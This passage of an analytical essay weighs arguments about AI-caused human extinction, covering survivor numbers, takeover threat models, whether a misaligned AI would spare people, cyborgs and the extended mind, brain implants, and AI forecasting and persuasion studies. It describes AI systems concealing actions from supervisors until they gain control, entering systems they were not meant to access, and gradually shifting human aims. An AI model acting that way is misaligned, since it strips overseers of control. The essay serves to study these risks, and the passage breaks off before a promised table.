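A population can survive falling below a genetic minimum. Rodriguez notes that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. Those 350 people, however, lived among much larger populations and did not have to produce everything they used.

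The disagreement over thresholds matters less for a single disaster than it seems to. Even Smith's threshold of 14,000 is less than a fiftieth of 820,000, and a disaster would have to kill about 99.9998% of humanity to leave fewer survivors than that threshold.

But the 820,000 people would be scattered. If they were spread evenly, each would have about 180 square kilometres of land. Rodriguez expects them to live in separate bands of hundreds or thousands, which would have to be large enough to last or else find one another. She worries that they might avoid contact for fear of infection. RAND counts isolation as protection against a pandemic, but it could also leave each band with too few people to continue.

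Rodriguez also questions Fuller's emphasis on human intelligence. She cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of the Franklin Expedition, whose members were fit, highly trained and well supplied but died in the Arctic because they lacked the local Inuit's hunting methods, which had taken generations to develop. After a collapse, the people most likely to survive might be the world's one to two billion subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. Everyone else would have a "grace period" of perhaps one to ten years to learn from them while living on leftover supplies.

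### Why separate groups help

Rodriguez's strongest argument for survival is that many separate groups would all have to fail. If there are *n* groups, each has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

P(extinction) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

She imagines eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of all 800 dying out would be about 1 in 3,000. With 820,000 survivors there would be 82 such groups, and the chance of losing them all would be 44%. If each of those 82 groups had a 90% chance of dying out instead, the chance of losing them all would fall below 1 in 5,000.

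The formula works for droughts, failed harvests and local epidemics, which strike some groups and miss others. Rodriguez warns that it underestimates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. A worldwide nuclear winter would link them to some extent, though she expects its effects to vary from place to place.

### A disaster that does not end

The strongest reply to RAND is that a capable agent can keep attacking survivors, whereas a pandemic or a war ends. The agent could therefore cause extinction without killing almost everyone at once, as a passing disaster would have to. If it halved the number of survivors every year, and they could not replace their losses, 820,000 people would fall below Marin's threshold of 98 within 14 years.

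A persisting agent also links the fates of groups that have no contact with one another. Suppose there is a probability *q* that it can and will reach every group, and that otherwise they face only independent local dangers. Then

P(extinction) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>

The probability of extinction is at least *q*, however many groups of survivors there are. If *q* is 30%, extinction is at least 30% likely whether 820,000 or 820 million people survive the first attack. The number and dispersal of survivors still matter if the agent fails, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is to fail.

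The agent may not have to pursue people to kill them all. In Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, an AI that is entirely indifferent to people consumes plants, animals and eventually the sun's output for energy, and people die because their habitat is destroyed. Soares adds that the AI would have a motive to remove them anyway, because a humanity that had built one superintelligence might build a rival. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, predicts that a rush to smarter-than-human AI would most likely produce an AI that consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

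### Which of RAND's conditions the reply needs

Soares's indifferent AI does not meet RAND's first condition, because extinction is not its objective. RAND said that climate change on a lethal scale would have to be intentional because someone would need to hide it from human observers. But an AI that already has control doesn't need to hide anything, and could make the planet uninhabitable as a by-product of its industry. The third condition also matters much less by then, because the AI must deceive people, or otherwise stop them from resisting, only until it has control, and it doesn't need their help afterwards.

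*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes another route to catastrophe that involves no intention to kill everyone. In its story, robots become the main producers and consumers, people lose political power, and solar panels and other machine infrastructure gradually replace farms because they are more profitable. Most people starve, and the machines kill those who revolt. The story makes it easier to picture extinction without a plan to cause it, but it is not evidence that these events are likely. It also does not meet RAND's test, because the paper defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, and "almost all" can leave enough people to recover.

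The reply depends most on the second and fourth conditions. A machine that remakes the planet must control a great deal of physical equipment and power, repair and replace it without human workers. RAND thinks that if a pandemic killed enough people today, the infrastructure that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that still depended on human workers would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, but it could wait to attack until robots had taken over the work. In the race ending of AI 2027, the machines build their factories before they attack.

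Present systems do not meet these conditions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current AI could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, an AI would have to plan far better over long periods, conceal its actions from its supervisors, get into more of the systems that run the physical world and stop anyone from switching it off. Axios also points to recent AI agents that acted autonomously and harmfully. The Anthropic incidents show that models can already gain access to some systems they were not meant to enter, but running an industrial economy alone is a far larger task.

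In the argument behind the paperclip story, an AI that can do all this has already gained a decisive strategic advantage. Evidence that people recover well from plagues and famines therefore does little to answer the reply, but evidence that they could stop the AI from gaining that advantage would answer it.

### Whether a machine would spare anyone

Even an AI with complete control might leave some people alive, because doing so would take very little of its resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, estimated that killing humanity could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend far more than that on many things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well. An AI with a similarly faint concern for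 people might therefore keep them alive.

Ryan Greenblatt tries to put numbers on this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that a rapidly expanding AI economy would have to slow down by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, to keep people alive. If misaligned AIs took over, he would expect about a 25% chance of extinction. Most of that, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion, with smaller contributions from violence during the takeover and from AIs that actively want people dead. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

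0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his figures are guesses. One reader accepted the argument's structure but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

Soares says his post concerns only a completely indifferent AI, and he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But such an AI might build an improved copy of humanity and let the original die. A stronger goal might also outweigh a slight concern. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is an enormous amount of matter, so an AI would give it up for people only if it valued its last few galaxies much less than its first.

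A paperclip maximiser would leave no survivors unless sparing people was part of a bargain that produced more paperclips, because it values every additional paperclip as much as the one before and has no concern for people. The total extinction in the story therefore depends on the machine having one simple goal. An AI with a mixture of aims, which is closer to what developers have built, would be more likely to leave survivors.

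Competition among AIs could keep them from sparing humans. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems, since an AI that slowed down to preserve the human habitat might lose to one that didn't. This complicates Buterin's view that several AI powers of similar strength are safer than one. Having several might be safer only until people lose control of all of them, after which it might be more dangerous.

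### Survival without control

Taking control usually requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed around a thousand. The Dutch regained their independence five years later because other countries were still free to defeat Germany. After a worldwide takeover, no free countries would remain to help.

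In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between biological survival, civilisation's capacity to function, and people's influence over their future. A disaster can destroy one of these and leave another intact. Several endpoints are possible, and some can overlap.

| Endpoint | Who or what remains | Is it an existential catastrophe? | What human adaptability changes |
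|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | Yes | Makes it much less likely after a passing disaster |
| Collapse with recovery | People who can rebuild | No, if they also control their future | Makes it a more likely result of a severe disaster |
| Collapse without recovery | People who can never rebuild enough | Yes, if humanity's potential is drastically reduced | Probably makes it less likely, but the evidence is weaker |
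| Disempowerment | Perhaps billions of people, even prosperous ones | Yes, if the loss is permanent and drastic | Does little once another agent has secure control |

The evidence on collapse without recovery is weaker because people could survive a catastrophe without rebuilding. Rodriguez estimates how likely people would be to die out within about a generation, and leaves the risk of permanent technological stagnation for separate work. RAND warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A collapse can last for centuries and still end in recovery, so a failure to rebuild by a certain date would not show that the collapse was permanent.

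Sienicki and Sienicki's probability calculation shows how much the adaptability objection can achieve. Let *C* be the probability that AI causes a disaster on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* the probability that humanity then avoids every existential endpoint. Let *G* be the probability of reaching such an endpoint without a disaster of that kind, for example by gradually handing over control. Then

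existential risk = *C*(1 − *Q*) + *G*

If *C* is 20%, *Q* is 50% and *G* is 5% (all invented figures), the risk is 15%. If better preparation raised *Q* to 90%, the risk would fall to 7%, including the same 5 points from *G*. But food stores and farming skills raise *Q* only in futures where survivors would be free to rebuild. People avoid every endpoint only if they survive and also keep or regain control.

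Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using "existential risk" primarily for extinction because most of the AI debate concerns extinction, though they acknowledge that the wider literature also includes permanent collapse and dystopia. This usage is clear, but under it a world in which an AI kept a few thousand people in an enclosure forever would not be an existential catastrophe.

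RAND's own experts have disagreed along similar lines. In a panel discussion reported by The Debrief, Kalra and Welburn did not see AI as an irreversible threat at present, and Kalra pointed to humanity's long record of resilience. Boudreaux and Alstott saw a threat to humanity's future, and noted that AI could have catastrophic effects other than extinction.

Survivors' adaptability might help make their disempowerment permanent. Fuller observed that people tend to come to want the world they expect to get. Survivors who adjusted well to life under a machine's control might be healthier and happier than those who kept resisting, and might raise children who saw no reason to resist.

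## Whether the argument needs a sharp line between humans and machines

Counting the survivors of an AI catastrophe requires being able to tell them apart from the AI that killed the others. Fuller doubts that this is possible. He objects that Bostrom separates humans too sharply from machines, but he treats three distinctions as one, even though each can draw the line in a different place.

- The body line separates flesh from silicon, or from whatever else machines consist of.
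- The interest line separates those whose goals an activity serves from those whose goals it ignores.
- The control line separates those who can stop an activity from those who cannot.

A cochlear implant makes a woman part machine without changing her interests or her power. A dictator has the same kind of body as his subjects, but he ignores their interests and they cannot stop him. The argument relies on differences in interests and power, so Fuller's objection succeeds only if it blurs those differences.

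Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define the control line exactly. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if every member suddenly agreed that they should. The definition doesn't depend on what the system is made of or how intelligent it is. A virus can kill a much cleverer animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger think an AI system might become unstoppable in a similar way. They draw the interest line at survival, so a prepotent system counts as misaligned if it would make the Earth unsurvivable for humanity.

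### Which steps need which line

| Step in the argument | Line it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone builds a superintelligence | None |
| 2. Its final goal gives no weight to human life | Interest |
| 3. It seeks resources and protects itself | None |
| 4. People are in the way | Interest, and body where people and machines need different things |
| 5. It gains a decisive strategic advantage | Control |
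| 6. It takes what people need, and humanity dies out | Body, at least enough to say who counts as humanity |

Step 1 doesn't need a sharp line between humans and machines, because Bostrom's definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of. Step 3 needs a different boundary, between what the system treats as part of itself and what it treats as raw material. People could be on either side of it, because a system might protect workers it needed much as it would protect its computers.

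The line between human and machine bodies matters at step 4 because people are fragile. They need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas engineers already build machines that work under the sea and on Mars. A cyborg who still has to breathe and eat is as fragile as anyone else. Critch and Krueger argue that most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone, so a prepotent system that nobody had tried to make safe would probably bring about one of them. They compare this to landing on a planet chosen at random. Developers don't choose their systems at random, however, and Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety.

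Fuller is right that the argument distinguishes humans from machines by their bodies. That distinction matters for what people need to live and for what "humanity" means. But the machine is dangerous because of its goal and its power, which concern interests and control.

### Minds that extend beyond the skull

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case that a mind can include things outside the body. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can check whether a shape fits by imagining it turned, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does.

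Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so they see no good reason to exclude it just because it is outside the skull. Under their rule, known as the parity principle, a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts as thinking when it happens elsewhere.

Clark and Chalmers then apply this to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries. They claim that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. If a twin with an identical brain had written "51st Street" in his own notebook, he would have a different belief.

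Otto's notebook meets four conditions. He relies on it constantly, can consult it easily, automatically trusts what he finds there, and consciously accepted the information in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. They think another person could also hold some of someone's beliefs, for example in an unusually interdependent couple. They conclude that Otto is a combination of a body and a notebook, and that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

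### Whether a tool becomes part of the mind

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply with a joke in which they ask why the pencil thought that two and two make four, and answer on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that a thing is part of a mind because it is closely connected to one. The neurons that make a muscle contract, for example, are connected to the muscle but aren't part of it.

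They argue that the kind of process inside the thing is what matters, and they propose two tests. The first is that thinking must involve content that doesn't depend on convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, and the writing in Otto's notebook gets its meaning the same way, whereas patterns of neurons don't need such an agreement. The second is that a process must work in the way that mental processes do, and they think the evidence shows that brains handle information differently from cameras, DVD players and other tools. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process mental. They also claim only that human thinking does stay inside the head, and allow that it could have been otherwise.

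Clark, in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, blames much of the dispute on "crossed wires". In a passage that Aizawa (2010) quotes in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, Clark says it hardly makes sense to ask whether a pencil, or a single neuron, is "cognitive" by itself. On this view, it is the whole system that thinks. Aizawa answers that he and Adams had originally written about processes, not objects, and asks whether calling the left half of the brain cognitive really makes no sense.

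Clark also offers a counterexample to the test about convention. Someone who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles is surely thinking, even though the circles are a symbol with a conventional meaning. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention gives the circles their meaning on paper, but the mental image may get its meaning in another way. As for the second test, the parts of a system need not work alike. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark on hybrid processes whose inner and outer parts are very different in nature "yet deeply integrated and complementary".

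Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They seem to be right, because Clark and Chalmers appeal to what the notebook does as well as to its connection with Otto. If Otto always carried a stone and trusted it completely, he still couldn't use it to look up where the museum was. There is still a real disagreement about whether doing the same job as memory is enough. Adams and Maher hold that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole also takes responsibility for what it means.

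The paperclip argument doesn't depend on whether Clark and Chalmers are right. If they are, Otto's mind still has a boundary, because it includes his own notebook but not his neighbour's. Extending the mind may even make control more important, because a thief who rewrote the notebook could make part of Otto's memory serve the thief's interests, for example by sending him to the wrong street.

### When the tool supplies the ideas

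In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for creative work that people and generative AI may share. Such work lies between what a person intends and steers from within and what extends into outside tools. Unlike a notebook, which gives back only what somebody wrote in it, generative AI produces new text and images.

Suppose a writer asks for help with a speech and accepts most of the sentences the system suggests. She had not consciously accepted those sentences beforehand, so they fail the last of Otto's four conditions. If the suggestions also change what she wants to argue, it becomes hard to say whose goal the speech serves. This blurs the line between human and machine interests, which Otto's notebook did not, and so it challenges the paperclip story more seriously than an implant that only makes someone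 faster. A misaligned system might never have to defeat people if it could gradually change their aims. The blurring would make a takeover harder to notice and possibly easier to carry out.

*Instrumental succession* goes further and describes the merger of humans and AI as already under way, since people built language models from human thought. It criticises the usual picture of humans and AI as separate parties whose interests may or may not match. But it also warns that a few powerful people and organisations are setting the terms of the merger, often without enough deliberation. This complaint about control would make little sense if merging had removed the difference between those who decide and those who don't.

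### Haraway's cyborgs

Donna Haraway challenged the line between body and machine long before Fuller did. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, first published in 1985, Haraway (1991) argues that late twentieth-century science and technology had broken down the boundaries between humans and animals, organisms and machines, and the physical and the non-physical. She asks why our bodies should end at the skin, and finds "no fundamental, ontological separation" between machine and organism in formal knowledge. Fuller accuses Bostrom of needing almost exactly this separation.

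Haraway calls her essay an ironic political myth, so it isn't meant as a proof about minds. Its politics are useful here because she doesn't think blurring the line between humans and machines makes people free. From one point of view, she writes, a cyborg world means "the final imposition of a grid of control on the planet". From another, it means people who no longer fear their kinship with animals and machines. She wants readers to keep both in view. Her real-life cyborgs include village women in Southeast Asia who worked for Japanese and American electronics firms. Their work tied them closely to production machinery that they didn't own.

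Parts of the essay are closer to Fuller's position. Near the end, Haraway writes that machines "do not dominate or threaten us" because they are part of us and we can be responsible for them. Her claim may hold for a prosthetic limb or an assembly line, where any domination comes from the people who own the equipment. But it assumes that somebody can take responsibility for the machine, and step 5 of the paperclip argument describes a machine for which nobody can.

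Vallor takes the opposite view in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, but it doesn't settle the matter either. She wants to keep a firm distinction between human minds and machines. She objects to calling AI tools "superhuman" when, in her view, they feel nothing and have no moral intelligence, and she points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for running faster than people. She still agrees that putting powerful but unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that governments need to control it better. Vallor and Haraway disagree about the difference between people and machines, but both could accept that a machine that feels nothing might plan better than its makers.

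### One enterprise in three versions

To see what changes when humans are part of the system, we can imagine a paperclip enterprise that can outplan any human being and whose only final goal is to make more paperclips.

In this version, the maximiser has no human parts. Robots dig the ore, bend the wire, guard the factories and repair one another. The goal is as harmful as in the original story. Outsiders can attack the machinery, but there is nobody inside to persuade, bribe or arrest. "Humanity is destroyed" has its plainest meaning here, because when the last person dies, nothing that remains could be considered human.

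**Paid employees.** The same planning system now hires people to run its mines, guard its sites and talk to politicians. Philosophers of the extended mind usually treat machines as extensions of a person's mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* considers the reverse, in which people extend a machine's thinking. These employees might be an example, but they can stop working for the system whether or not they are parts of its mind.

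None of the enterprise's staff needs to want a world full of paperclips. The accountant wants a salary and the guard wants a pension, while the enterprise's goal remains as harmful as before. Outsiders have many more ways to resist than they would against an automated enterprise, since staff can strike, leak plans or take jobs elsewhere. But the staff also protect the enterprise, because they vote and have families who depend on their wages, and a government that would bomb an automated factory might hesitate to bomb one with 5,000 people inside.

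This version exposes a gap in the idea of prepotence. If the enterprise can't run without its staff, it isn't prepotent, because everyone on Earth could agree to stop it and the staff would stop working. In practice, people whose livelihoods depend on an employer rarely join such an agreement. The enterprise could therefore kill a great many people without being unstoppable in Critch and Krueger's sense. They briefly mention, but don't pursue, a related possibility in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does.

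Until robots can do every job, the enterprise has to keep its employees alive. It might leave them as the only people in the world, which could be an existential catastrophe but would not be extinction. Once robots can do every job, this version of the argument becomes the same as the version without human parts.

**Managers with implants.** Twenty managers run the enterprise through implants that join their brains to the planning software so closely that nobody can tell whether the managers or the software made a given plan. Whether the goal is still harmful depends on what the managers still care about. If their affection for other people influences the system's decisions, paperclips are no longer its only final goal, and it might spare their families and perhaps many others. If the implants have left them caring only about paperclips, the goal is as harmful as before, because human brains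 in the system don't guarantee a harmless goal, as the dictator example shows.

Managers sleep, eat and have home addresses, so outsiders could arrest them. But switching off the software might injure them, and if Clark and Chalmers are right, it could be an attack on a person even without physical harm. A court might refuse to order the shutdown, even if it would readily order a company to unplug a server. The conflict over control is now between two groups of people, which makes the situation look more like a coup than a war against machines.

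If everyone else died, twenty members of *Homo sapiens* would remain. Humanity would not yet be extinct, although twenty is well below even the lowest estimate of how many people it would need to recover. It is much less clear whether their survival would preserve anything that people now value. Adding Fuller's cyborgs changes who can resist and makes the last step of the argument ambiguous, but the enterprise is still unsafe.

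### What counts as human survival

The ambiguity grows if nobody with an ordinary human body remains. Critch and Krueger mention two imagined futures of this kind. In one, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, people replace themselves with digital emulations of their own minds. In the other, from the economist Robin Hanson, human-like emulations, modified and selected for their productivity, do most of the work in the economy. It is unclear whether humanity would be extinct if such emulations kept running after the last biological human had died.

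Critch and Krueger leave the question open. They suspect that the answer makes little difference to most current approaches to existential safety, though it might become important later. This is reasonable for an engineer, since a method that stops an AI system from killing people is useful however "human" is defined. Someone who has to judge whether a particular future is a catastrophe would find it harder to postpone the question.

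In his 2015 IEET article, Fuller leans towards counting the emulations. He notes that Linnaeus named our species *sapiens* for its mind rather than its shape, and asks whether such a mind might be better off outside the body of an upright ape. He contrasts Aubrey de Grey, who wants to extend the life of the ordinary human body indefinitely, with Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to leave it behind. But if the body is optional, we still need to know what is required to count. The twenty managers have clever minds and human brains, but if they care only about paperclips, they may be worse heirs to humanity than a kind and curious emulation.

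*Mind Everywhere* anticipates cyborgs and other composite beings that are neither simply human nor simply machine, and calls for ethical and legal rules that don't depend on choosing between the two. The interest and control lines offer a start. A paperclip maximiser might keep a million emulated engineers because they were useful, copying the productive ones and deleting the rest. Even if they all counted as human, this would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost nearly all its potential. If the emulations ran their own affairs, had new generations and could change course, the case for calling this future a catastrophe would rest mainly on the loss of biological humans.

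How that loss came about would matter too. Critch and Krueger observe that extinction could be voluntary, and suggest that readers who care about the difference take "human extinction" to mean involuntary extinction. A population that freely moved into computers over several centuries would differ greatly from one that a machine had scanned and killed. But people who have been altered may not be reliable judges of whether they chose freely. If an implant changes what someone wants, she may sincerely approve of it afterwards. What she wanted beforehand and whether she could have refused are better evidence.

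Consciousness is the hardest part of the question. Vallor writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", and if that were also true of emulations, a world full of them would contain nobody who could enjoy it or suffer in it. The emulations might still write novels, hold elections and mourn their dead as people do now. Someone deciding whether to be emulated would have to settle beforehand whether emulations are conscious, because one that felt nothing could give the same reassuring answers as a conscious one.

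## Whether humans combined with machines can keep up with machines alone

Cyborgs could resist a misaligned superintelligence only if joining people to machines made those people nearly as capable as the superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered brain–computer interfaces and judged them an unlikely route to superintelligence. A year later, Fuller asked where the cyborgs were in Bostrom's scenario, as if Bostrom had overlooked them.

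### Bostrom's case against implants

Bostrom's discussion runs from about page 44 to page 47 of the book, according to *SRG 4*, the notes for a 2014 online reading group. He starts with the dangers of surgery, which include infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and impaired thinking. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Someone with a severe disability might accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit.

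Bostrom doubts that brain implants would let people keep up with machines. Healthy people can already get most of what an implant could offer by using their eyes, ears and hands with an ordinary computer. The retina alone sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the brain devotes a large region, the visual cortex, to interpreting this data. Extra input would do little to speed up thinking unless the rest of the brain could process it, and that would mean replacing most of the brain. Anyone able to do that could build a human-level AI instead, without surgery. Bostrom also rejects copying thoughts directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

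The argument from surgical risk is the most likely to weaken over time, since surgery improves. The argument from the retina covers only what goes into the brain, and people are far slower at getting information out. A blog post by Paradromics, an American company that makes brain implants, describes an estimate by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, a millionth of what the retina takes in. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles the large volume of signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which reduces it to the few bits a person acts on. If they are right, the bottleneck is in the thinking, and a faster connection would not remove it. Their estimate supports Bostrom's argument about input and suggests that a similar limit applies to output.

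The same chapter also covers wider human–machine hybrids. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks a large connected system of people might become superintelligent through better communication, incentives and ways of pooling information, and that the internet is a candidate. His 2003 paper was more restrictive and did not count corporations or the scientific community as superintelligences. In the reading group's discussion, one participant suggested that an organisation of people with ever better AI could keep AI development under control. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Bostrom therefore did not ignore hybrids, though Fuller could still object that he gave them too little weight.

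### What implants can do in 2026

Researchers often test an implant by asking someone to select squares on a grid with a cursor, and then calculate

bits per second = log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

where *N* is the number of squares. With 33 squares, each correct selection is worth 5 bits.

The highest reported rate is 11.32 bits a second, from one participant in a trial by Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company. Laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so small differences between their rates mean little. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record"), reports that Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings. Signals from individual neurons drift over time, so the software that translates them (the decoder) gradually makes more mistakes. With the new model, some decoders lasted for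 weeks instead of days, and some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes 21 users of the Neuralink implant. One of them passed 10 bits a second in his first week, compared with the 8 to 10 it gives for able-bodied people using a mouse, and he used the implant to feed himself with a robotic arm. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes the British study, which tests whether the device is safe and works for people with paralysis.

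University researchers have tested longer use. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a 45-year-old man left paralysed and barely able to speak by motor neurone disease. Over 19 months he used an implant with 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours, with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated nearly two million words by attempting to speak, at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 92% of his sentences at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself. In a separate cursor-control test, he reached 2.90 bits a second.

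In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two people with paralysis typed by attempting to move their fingers. One reached 110 characters (22 words) a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, and the other reached 47 characters a minute. The faster speed is 81% of an able-bodied person's speed on a smartphone, according to Nature Asia.

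The table's rough conversions of speech and typing into bits assume five characters per word and about one bit per character, close to the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate for English.

| Trial | People behind the result | Purpose | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, cursor | 1 | Computer control despite paralysis | 11.32 |
| Card and colleagues, speech | 1 | Conversation and writing | about 4.7 |
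| Card and colleagues, cursor | The same man | Computer control | 2.90 |
| Jude and colleagues, typing | 2 | Writing | about 1.8 and 0.8 |

These devices greatly help people who cannot move or speak. A healthy person would gain very little, since even the record rate is only 1.1 to 1.4 times the normal rate with a mouse. None of these trials were designed to improve memory or reasoning.

Paradromics (2026) reports much higher figures, 204 and 232 bits a second, in two sheep. Researchers played tones to the sheep, and software identified each tone from their brain signals. The figures measure how much information the electrodes can pick up, not how fast a sheep or a person could express a thought.

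The recent progress also came largely from better AI. Neuralink's longer-lasting decoders depend on a trained model, and both university systems use language models to work out the likely words. Implants may therefore keep improving as AI does, but that gives little reason to expect people with implants to overtake AI.

### The claim about people who act with AI's help

Most people already combine with AI without surgery, by using it on a screen. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that an AI working alone is not meaningfully smarter than people who can use AI themselves. Human brains have barely changed since before people had technology, they argue, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools, which makes them "superintelligent" in a sense compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so each improvement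 in AI also makes its users more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that people working with machines can't always keep up with machines alone. In chess, for example, a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Machines win at chess because they calculate so fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such speed matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers give the fast part to a narrow automatic system and people keep control of the whole.

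Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI systems become much easier to control if they are never much more capable than people who have AI. In that case, a superintelligence would face people with comparable powers, so it would be much less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is step 5 of the paperclip argument.

A simple argument comes close to proving that humans combined with machines can keep up with machines alone. A person who has an AI can always repeat its answer, so the pair need never do worse than the AI alone. But this assumes that the person knows when to defer, has time to be involved, and has the same AI. People with last year's model may fall well short of this year's model working alone, and people whose AI is misaligned can't rely on it to help them.

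### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already near that limit.

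AI forecasting has improved quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals, working as a team, led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap in spring 2025 had been 20 points.

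The tie fits their prediction, which was about trained people and teams. The Cup result is some evidence against it, though a single contest involves luck and neither set of questions was limited to geopolitics. If chance limits everyone's accuracy, the bots should now stop improving at about the professionals' level. But the two would also tie if the bots were in the process of overtaking the professionals, so the 2027 results will be more informative. To test the broader claim about people aided by AI, a tournament would also need professionals who saw the bots' forecasts before making their own.

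Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most tests of persuasion involve too little sacrifice by the person being persuaded. In one, the largest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The complaint also applies to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with almost 77,000 people in Britain. It found that developers can make chatbots considerably more persuasive on political questions, but participants gave up nothing by agreeing with the chatbots.

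Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues came closer to a fair test in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants could earn money by answering quiz questions correctly. During the quiz, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person chatted with them and tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The researchers paid the human persuaders extra if they succeeded. Participants followed the AI more often than they followed the human persuaders, including when it steered them towards wrong answers that reduced their earnings.

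This is evidence against the prediction, because the participants acted slightly against their own interests. It isn't decisive, since the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or fraudsters. Losing part of a quiz bonus is also very different from handing over one's savings or helping an AI to escape. But the AI was a 2024 model, and much more capable ones have replaced it.

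### When a person improves on an AI's answers

Suppose an AI gives answers and a person checks each one. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the person spoils by changing them. The team is right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The AI alone is right with probability *a*, so the team does better only if

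(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*

The table shows how the effect of human review changes as the AI improves, assuming the reviewer corrects 30% of the AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

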